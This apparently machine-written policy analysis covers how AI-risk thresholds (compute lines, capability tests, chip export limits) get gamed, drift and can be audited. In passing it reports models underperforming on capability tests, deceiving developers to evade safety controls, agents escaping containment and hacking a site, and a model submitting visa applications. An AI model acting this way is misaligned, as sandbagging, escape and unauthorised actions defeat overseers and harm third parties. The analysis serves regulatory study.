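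Later rules build on the same list of controlled chips. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered some exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, can qualify. A chip must meet this condition:

performance < 21,000 AND memory bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second

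A chip must be under both limits to get the lenient treatment, so exceeding either one brings back the presumption of denial. Slowing down one part of a chip that exceeds both limits would therefore no longer help.

The 2026 policy also makes it hard to design a chip to fit the limits. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must choose a sample and test it.

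A limit on shipping chips doesn't stop customers from renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, therefore requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined performance of 12 million, equivalent to 2,500 chips at the original threshold of 4,800. The total includes all data centres that share their work as a unified whole, so an operator can't lower it by dividing the same capacity among connected buildings.

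The rules of 2023 and November 2026 closed gaps that earlier ones had left, while the January 2026 policy loosened the controls on some chips. Complicated rules can also deter legitimate sales. In comments on the 2022 version, one party warned that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" by stopping such sales. These lost sales are false alarms too, even though no official flagged them, and a regulator who counts only licence applications won't see them.

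### Gathering just below a cut-off

Companies in other fields also change their behaviour to stay below legal thresholds. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Using data from 1995 to 2007, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that France had more than twice as many manufacturing firms with 49 employees as with 50. It estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

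Some of that gap may be due to misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues argued in 2022 that many French firms under-report their workforce, since the gap is much smaller in payroll records than in the firms' own declarations. A regulator can correct misreporting with better measurement, but that can't stop firms from choosing to stay small.

When a second measurement sets how strict a standard is, companies may change that measurement to get an easier target. Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets change in steps. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that cars gathered just above the weights at which the target eased. It estimated that manufacturers had made about a tenth of Japanese cars heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. The rule was meant to save fuel, but it encouraged manufacturers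 to add weight, which increases fuel use.

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, models this behaviour as a game in which the rule-maker publishes a rule and each party then decides whether to pay to change its measurements. Suppose a capability test has a cut-off of 60, being flagged triggers a duty that costs $1 million, and lowering a model's score by one point costs its developer $200,000 in lost performance.

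1. A developer gains by dropping to 60 if that costs less than the duty. This is true for models up to 1,000,000/200,000 = 5 points above the cut-off.
2. All models between 60 and 65 therefore end up at 60, and the rule flags only those above 65.
3. If the regulator publishes a cut-off of 55 instead, models between 55 and 60 drop to 55. The rule then flags the models above 60, as the regulator first intended.

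The lower cut-off restores the intended flags, but developers of models between 55 and 60, most of which are harmless, now spend up to $1 million each on making their products worse. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues found that this is a general problem, since toughening a rule against gaming also makes it harder for people who deserve a good result to get one.

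The affected band is wider when a flag leads to a costlier duty. Developers will give up at most a quarter of a point to avoid a $50,000 reporting duty, but they would give up as many as 100 points to avoid a ban that costs $20 million, so under such a ban a test scored out of 100 would flag nobody. The cost of lowering the measurement matters just as much. Cutting training compute is expensive because it usually reduces capability. But a developer who can make a model underperform only on the test loses almost nothing, and then no cut-off on that test will work.

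Introducing duties in steps reduces the incentive to stay just below a cut-off. Suppose the $1 million duty were split into four duties of $250,000, with cut-offs five points apart. Developers would then drop at most 1.25 points at each cut-off, instead of five at a single one. In France, by contrast, many duties on firms start at the same number of employees.

### How a fixed compute line drifts

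A fixed compute threshold misses more of the dangerous systems as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer catch it.

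The nine-month doubling time comes from older models, and the current one could be shorter or longer. If it were half as long, the two-year factor would be 40 instead of six. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits grow with model size, and concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests. If that is right, a compute line loses sensitivity more slowly among small models, where most of its misses are. A regulator should therefore measure the gain in models near the line.

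Growth in compute has the opposite effect, because more models cross the line. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will follow. In its median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years.

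| Scenario | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

A law could flag more models than this, because Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where most models attract attention.

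*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited earlier for its median projections, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the European line of 10^25 by the end of 2028. It also projects rapid growth, but this is only weak confirmation because it relies mainly on Epoch AI's data. Both projections extrapolate from early 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A line at 10^26 would then be less than a thousandth of the compute used by the largest models.

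Whether these extra flags are false alarms depends on what "dangerous" means. If a model is dangerous because it can help someone make a weapon, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should be at least as dangerous as one trained with the same compute in 2025, so more flags would mean more danger. But if "dangerous" refers to how much risk a model adds, the 2028 model could be less dangerous than it would have been in 2025, because defences may have improved or equally capable models may already be freely available. Critics who say that a growing list of flagged models proves a threshold is too low are assuming something like this second definition.

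### The line after two years

Suppose the three compute lines in the invented population are a factor of six apart, and that two years later the share of new models that are dangerous is still 20 in 1,000 and Signal A's cut-off has not changed. If dangerous models now need only a sixth of the compute, the cut-off catches the share of them that the next higher line used to catch. If harmless models now use six times as much compute, the cut-off flags the share of them that the next lower line used to flag.

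| Change over two years | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 98 | 398 |
| Dangerous models need a sixth of the compute | 12 | 98 | 698 |
| Harmless models use six times the compute | 6 | 294 | 594 |
| Both | 12 | 294 | 894 |

With both changes, the threshold is barely better than flagging every model, which results in a loss of 980 units. Moving it no longer helps much. Raising it sixfold brings false alarms back to 98 but misses more than 12 dangerous models. Lowering it to a sixth brings misses back to six but produces more than 294 false alarms.

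The last row is a bad case because the two kinds of model move in opposite directions. If the developers of dangerous models also used six times as much compute, the two changes would cancel out for those models, leaving six misses and 294 false alarms. Raising the line sixfold would then remove 196 false alarms but add six misses, which is worthwhile only if r is below about 33. At r = 50, the regulator should leave the line where it is. But if only the dangerous models changed, needing a sixth of the compute, lowering the line sixfold would reduce the weighted error total from 698 units to 594. A regulator therefore needs to know which models are getting smaller and which are getting larger before moving the line, and it can't learn this from the growth of the largest training run alone.

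### Ways of updating the line

Every way of keeping a rule current makes it harder for developers to know in advance what will apply to them.

| Remedy | What it handles well | What developers can't know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Slow, steady drift | The next number, though they know when it may change |
| Amendment by the regulator | Sudden changes and gaps in the text | Both the number and the date |
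| Line relative to the leading models | Growth in the number of flags | Their rivals' results |
| Hidden or changing tests | Preparation for a known test | The questions, or the exact cut-off |

**Scheduled review** reduces certainty for developers the least, but the threshold becomes outdated between reviews. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a threshold is off by a factor of 2.5 after one year and 16 after three. A review may also leave the threshold unchanged. The Center for Data Innovation points out that California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, whereas the European Commission can amend its thresholds itself as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

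**Amendment by the regulator** is quicker, because the Commission can act without a vote of the full European Parliament. The Commission still needs a method for choosing the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests convening an expert panel regularly and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. If reaching a reference score took 10^25 operations when the rule began and takes 2 × 10^24 now, the threshold would fall to a fifth of its old value.

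Such a formula is easier to predict than an official's judgment, but it relies on a benchmark. A developer who tuned a small model narrowly to that benchmark could lower the threshold for everyone. The formula also corrects only for dangerous systems the threshold misses, not for harmless ones it flags. At the price used earlier, a run of 2 × 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million in computing, so the lower threshold would cover many small developers. It would suit a duty to report much better than a duty to undergo a long evaluation.

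Advance notice makes an amendment easier to adapt to, but it also gives people time to act before the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a request for longer notice of its 2022 rule, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. For AI models, a law could apply whichever threshold was in force when training began. Developers could then plan a run with confidence, but the old threshold's errors would remain for models already in training.

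A threshold set relative to the leading models would keep the number of flags manageable. The European legal test is already relative, although the compute presumption isn't. If the threshold were a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 would exceed it in Epoch AI's median scenario. The other two scenarios give 3 and 56, so even this count is uncertain.

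But a relative line stops flagging models that may be just as dangerous as before. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a run that is the largest today will be less than a tenth of the largest in about 18 months. A new model trained then with the same compute would escape the rule, even though better algorithms would probably make it more capable than the old one. Exempting the new model is reasonable only if defences improve just as fast. Where they don't, the regulator can keep a fixed test for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and flag any model that meets either criterion.

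Developers would also find a relative line hard to plan around. One company's unexpectedly large training run could suddenly release its competitors from their duties, and if a company kept its compute secret, others could only guess where the line was. Basing each year's line on the previous year's largest run would give developers a published number, though a line based on the current largest run would be about 4.6 times as high.

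**Hidden or changing tests** make it harder to design a product just to pass the test. Volkswagen exploited a fixed laboratory test by equipping diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned on the full emission controls only then. In 2015, American regulators said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. European regulators later added tests in ordinary traffic, where conditions vary.

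Developers lose little certainty when a test's questions are secret if the regulator publishes the subjects, the difficulty and the pass mark, as examination boards do. They lose more when the cut-off is secret or random. In the earlier example, if the regulator drew the cut-off at random from between 50 and 70 after developers had submitted their models, lowering a score by one point would reduce the chance of a flag by 5 percentage points. When the duty costs $1 million, this would save a developer $50,000 on average, less than the $200,000 needed to lower the score, so no developer would do it. With a $20 million ban, each point would save $1 million on average, and developers would still lower their scores.

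A random cut-off also gives a model with a score of 55 a one-in-four chance of being flagged. Drawing one cut-off per year would treat models with equal scores the same within a year, but not from one year to the next. This unequal treatment may be acceptable when a flag leads to an evaluation, much as tax authorities choose some returns for audit at random, but it would be hard to defend when a flag keeps a product off the market. A compute threshold has to be public in any case, because developers need to know it before they commit money to a training run.

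## Measuring the rule's errors once it is in force

Suppose the regulator adopts the staged procedure. Signals A (compute) and B (a capability test) together flag about 249 of the 1,000 invented models, and experts then evaluate those and clear about 220. The false alarms soon become visible, and developers who paid for unnecessary tests have good reason to publicise them. Nobody examines the 751 unflagged models, so a dangerous one among them is likely to go unnoticed until it causes harm.

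A regulator who relies on what is visible will therefore tend to raise the threshold. Successful flags add to this pressure, because when safeguards stop a dangerous model from doing harm, people can easily mistake the flag for a false alarm.

### Correcting for models nobody examined

If experts examine only flagged models, every dangerous model they know about is a flagged one. The rule's measured sensitivity is then 100 percent, even if it flags models at random. Statisticians call this verification bias. Broemeling's example is the exercise stress test for heart disease. Some patients who test positive have an angiogram, which shows whether their arteries are blocked, but very few who test negative do.

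Examining some unflagged models reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose the regulator uses only signal A, and examines all 112 flagged models and a random sixth of the 888 unflagged ones. Assume for now that the examination is always accurate.

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all examined | 14 | 98 |
| Unflagged, examined | 1 | 147 |
| Unflagged, not examined | 5 | 735 |

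Among the examined models, signal A flagged 14 of 15 dangerous ones and 98 of 245 harmless ones. Its sensitivity appears to be 93 percent instead of 70, and its false-alarm rate 40 percent instead of 10. The standard correction uses the examined models to estimate the rest:

1. One in 148 of the examined unflagged models is dangerous.
2. At the same rate, all 888 unflagged models include six dangerous ones.
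3. The population therefore has 14 + 6 = 20 dangerous models and 98 + 882 = 980 harmless ones. Sensitivity is 14/20, or 70 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 98/980, or 10 percent.

The correction assumes that a model's chance of being examined depends only on whether the rule flagged it. If inspectors had picked the 148 because they looked suspicious, and had found four dangerous ones, the same steps would give 24 misses and a sensitivity of 37 percent. To avoid this bias, the regulator should record each model's chance of selection and weight the model by one divided by that chance, so that a model with a one-in-six chance counts as six.

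The corrected figure is also unstable when dangerous models are rare. About a third of the time, a random sixth of the unflagged models would include none of the six dangerous ones, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100 percent. About a quarter of the time, it would include two or more, and the estimate would be 54 percent or lower.

Broemeling shows that nobody can estimate either error rate without checking some unflagged cases, but two tests can still be compared. If signal A flags 14 dangerous models and signal B flags 16, B is 16/14, or 1.14, times as sensitive as A, however many dangerous models both missed. The regulator can therefore learn which signal is better, but not whether either is good enough.

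The same bias can affect the second stage of a procedure. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, estimates of accuracy are generally biased if they ignore that only some people went on to the later test. An evaluation that catches 95 percent of the dangerous models the signals flagged may catch a smaller share of those the signals missed, which could be harder to recognise.

### When the evaluation is wrong too

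The full evaluation in the running case misses 5 percent of dangerous models and wrongly calls 5 percent of harmless ones dangerous. With these error rates, using the full evaluation to judge signal A gives a badly wrong answer, even if experts evaluate every model.

1. The evaluation calls 68 of the 1,000 models dangerous. Of these, 19 really are and 49 are harmless.
2. If the errors are independent, signal A flags 13.3 of the 19 and 4.9 of the 49, or 18.2 in all.
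3. Signal A's sensitivity appears to be 18.2/68, or 27 percent, when it is really 70 percent.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive a formula for this error. With independent errors, the measured sensitivity is too low by

(1 − base rate) × (reference's false-alarm rate) × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate of the signal) / (share the reference calls dangerous).

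Here the error is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.60/0.068, or 43 percentage points. It is large because even a small share of the harmless models outnumbers the dangerous ones.

Shared errors can instead make sensitivity look too high. If signal A and the evaluation tend to be wrong about the same harmless models, with a correlation of 0.5, signal A flags about 37 of the 49 instead of five. Its sensitivity then appears to be 74 percent, slightly above the true value. A regulator who knows only how often signal A and the evaluation agree can't tell these cases apart.

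Under the formula, the error disappears when the reference never labels a harmless system dangerous. A second team could therefore re-examine all 68 models that the evaluation labeled dangerous. If the team clears the 49 harmless ones, signal A has flagged 13.3 of the remaining 19, which is the correct 70 percent. This result still assumes that the evaluation's misses are unrelated to signal A's.

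Another option is to re-examine only the models on which the signal and the evaluation disagree. Subtil and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration considers this method, called discrepant analysis, inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Nobody re-examines the cases where both tests are wrong. In the running case, the method would put signal A's sensitivity at 77 percent, which is closer to the true value than 27 percent, but it would require 144 re-examinations instead of 68. Subtil and colleagues were surprised to find that it was the best method in some conditions.

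Correcting the figures by arithmetic takes less work, but a small error in the assumed error rates can change the result a lot. The evaluation would classify about 50 of the 888 models that signal A doesn't flag as dangerous. A regulator that knows the evaluation's error rates can calculate that about six really are. But if it took the false-alarm rate to be 4 percent instead of 5, it would get 16, and at 6 percent it would get a number below zero.

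### Random checks on unflagged models

The either-rule leaves 751 models unflagged, 1.2 of them dangerous. Suppose the regulator evaluates 75 of the unflagged models at random each year. On average, these checks catch 0.11 dangerous models, which is worth 5.7 units at r = 50. Testing creates a loss of 7.5 units and false alarms a loss of about 3.7, so the checks have a net loss of 5.5 units a year if their only benefit is catching dangerous models.

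Random checks of unflagged models help estimate how many dangerous ones the rule misses, but finding none is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share p of the unflagged models is dangerous, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Finding no dangerous models in 75 checks therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 4 percent of the unflagged models are dangerous, which could still be about 30 models. The either-rule's sensitivity would be 39 percent with 30 misses and is 94 percent with 1.2, so finding no dangerous models in the sample doesn't show whether the rule is excellent or poor.

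The limit falls slowly as the regulator adds checks. The regulator would need about 260 clean checks in one year to lower it to 1 percent, or about seven models, and about 475 to lower it to three models. The rule of three gives higher numbers of checks because it ignores how much of the group the regulator has already checked. Pooling 75 checks a year over four years would also give a limit of about 1 percent, but only if the rule's error rates stayed the same, and developers and technology are likely to change them in that time.

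Random checks are much better at exposing a large failure. If 30 unflagged models were dangerous, 75 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If ten were dangerous, the chance would be 63 percent. Suppose that discovering a 30-model failure would let the regulator catch half of those models the next year, saving 750 units. The checks would then be worth their cost of 5.5 units even if the chance of such a failure were only 1 in 100.

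The evaluation will also wrongly call three or four of the 75 models dangerous in a typical year. The regulator should have a second team confirm each such result before announcing that the rule missed a dangerous model, and should count only confirmed cases when applying the rule of three.

### Choosing which unflagged models to check

The regulator can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating them where misses are more likely. About 167 of the 751 unflagged models lie between signal A's compute line and the lower line, and they include 0.6 dangerous models on average. The other 584 also include 0.6. Checking 75 models in the band just below signal A's line would catch 0.26 dangerous ones on average. That is worth 12.8 units against a cost of about 11, so the checks are worthwhile even without counting what the regulator learns from them.

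Checks focused on suspected types of model can do better still. In the earlier example, where both signals miss the same four biological models, about 86 biological models would be unflagged. Evaluating 20 of them at random would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one dangerous model, compared with 33 percent for 75 checks spread over all the unflagged models.

But targeted checks only find the kinds of misses somebody already suspects. A reasonable plan for 75 checks might assign 30 to models just below the threshold, 20 to suspected types and 25 to models chosen at random from the rest. The regulator can still correct for verification bias as long as it chooses at random within each group and records each model's chance of selection.

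### The overlap between two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. A regulator can do the same with two signals. Suppose signal A flags 14 dangerous models, signal B flags 16, and both flag 11.2. Signal A has flagged 11.2/16, or 70 percent, of the models that B flagged. If it flags the same share of all dangerous models, there are 14/0.70 = 20 of them. The either-rule flags 14 + 16 − 11.2 = 18.8 of these and misses 1.2.

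This requires nothing extra, but it assumes that the signals' errors are independent. If their errors on dangerous models have a correlation of 0.5, both signals flag 13.0 models, and the method estimates 0.2 misses when there are 3.0. The method is most reassuring when the signals share a blind spot, which is when the regulator most needs a warning. It works better with signals that have little in common, such as a compute line and reports of real incidents.

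### Incident reports

An incident can reveal a dangerous model that the rule missed and that no test would have found. If incidents reveal five dangerous models and the rule had flagged three of them, its estimated sensitivity is 60 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 95 percent. The estimate will be too low if safeguards prevent incidents with flagged models, and too high if only the developers of flagged models have to report incidents.

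California's SB 53 has the latter problem. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the National Law Review. A developer whose models all fall below the law's compute threshold has no duty to report. The reports can show how dangerous the covered models are, but regulators can learn little from them about dangerous models below the threshold. Cal OES also invites confidential reports from the public on its official reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, and these could occasionally involve a smaller model.

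The law's definition of an incident also misses some dangerous events. It covers theft of a model or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

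Outsiders will see little of this evidence. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on incidents from 2027, but CalMatters (2025) says it will be anonymous, so readers won't know which models were involved. The state could make the report much more useful, without naming anyone, by giving each model's type and compute band and saying whether the developer had already identified it as dangerous. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before a model is released, but they are also confidential and come only from companies above the threshold.

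### Near misses and whistleblowers

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from June 2026, would require dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade human control, and serious incidents that only luck or an outsider prevented to be reported within seven days. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, giving particular weight to what they can do.

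To encourage honest reports, the bill would bar governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it, although officials could still act on a risk to public safety. It isn't clear whether a regulator could lower a threshold because of a developer's report if the lower threshold put new duties on that developer. A law of this kind should explicitly allow regulators to use reports to measure and correct the rule's errors.

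Federal officials have already acted on an incident without waiting for a law. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told AI companies to report incidents. California may also expand its own incident reporting duty. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends doing so and cites dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments.

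Whistleblowers can expose misses that a developer has hidden, such as by making a model underperform on the capability test. Their reports are too rare and irregular to give an error rate, and a year without any may only mean that employees are afraid to report. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 lost its protection for contractors during amendment, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes other late changes that weakened the safeguards. A regulator should therefore treat a credible whistleblower report as a reason to evaluate a model, but should not take an absence of reports as evidence that the rule is working.

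### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for the voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in September. According to the statement, as reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), each company will set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

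These audits could provide good evidence about safeguards and about whether companies' own evaluations are accurate. They will provide little evidence about developers that a compute line misses, because all six companies are large. They could still find dangerous models that the line misses within those companies if the auditors also examined a random sample of the smaller models below it. The next version of the accord could include this sampling, along with reporting of the results to the government in a common format.

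California's governor announced that two new laws will set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. The announcement also recommends independent testing for all AI companies, which would need further legislation. Testing smaller developers too would produce evidence about dangerous systems the rule misses, which audits of the six companies can't. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

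### What to publish, and when to change the rule

Each year, the regulator should publish how many models it screened, flagged, evaluated, cleared and left undecided, along with the time and money the evaluations took. For checks on unflagged models, it should explain how it chose them and report both the number of dangerous models found and the upper limit on how many were missed. Reporting "none in 75, so probably fewer than 30 in 751" is much more honest than reporting "no misses found". The regulator should also publish the figures below each year, because they can show that the rule needs changing. The 0.3 percent is the probability of danger above which an evaluation is worthwhile at r = 50.

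| Figure | Result that calls for a change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models just above and just below the line | Under 0.3% just above it, or over 0.3% just below it | Move the line |
| Share of dangerous models among those only one criterion flags | Under 0.3% | Drop or replace that criterion |
| Confirmed misses, including those found through incidents, by type of model | Several misses of the same type | Add a criterion or a separate line for that type |
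| Share of dangerous models in each band of the proxy | No clear rise as the proxy rises | Replace the proxy |
| Evaluation's results on models known to be dangerous | More than one in five missed | Stop letting the evaluation overturn flags |

A share as small as 0.3 percent is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a band's share is below that would take about 1,000 clean evaluations. The regulator will have to pool several years of data or fit a curve through all the bands. It should publish the uncertainty along with the estimate.

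After a single confirmed miss, the regulator should check more models before changing the threshold. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the either-rule misses 30 models instead of 1.2. Finding one or more confirmed misses in 75 random checks would be about eight times as likely if the rule missed 30, so it would raise that chance to nearly 50 percent. Finding two or more would raise it above 90 percent. The regulator could therefore announce in advance that one confirmed miss will double the next round of checks and that two will start a formal review. This would make it harder for anyone to explain away an unwelcome result.
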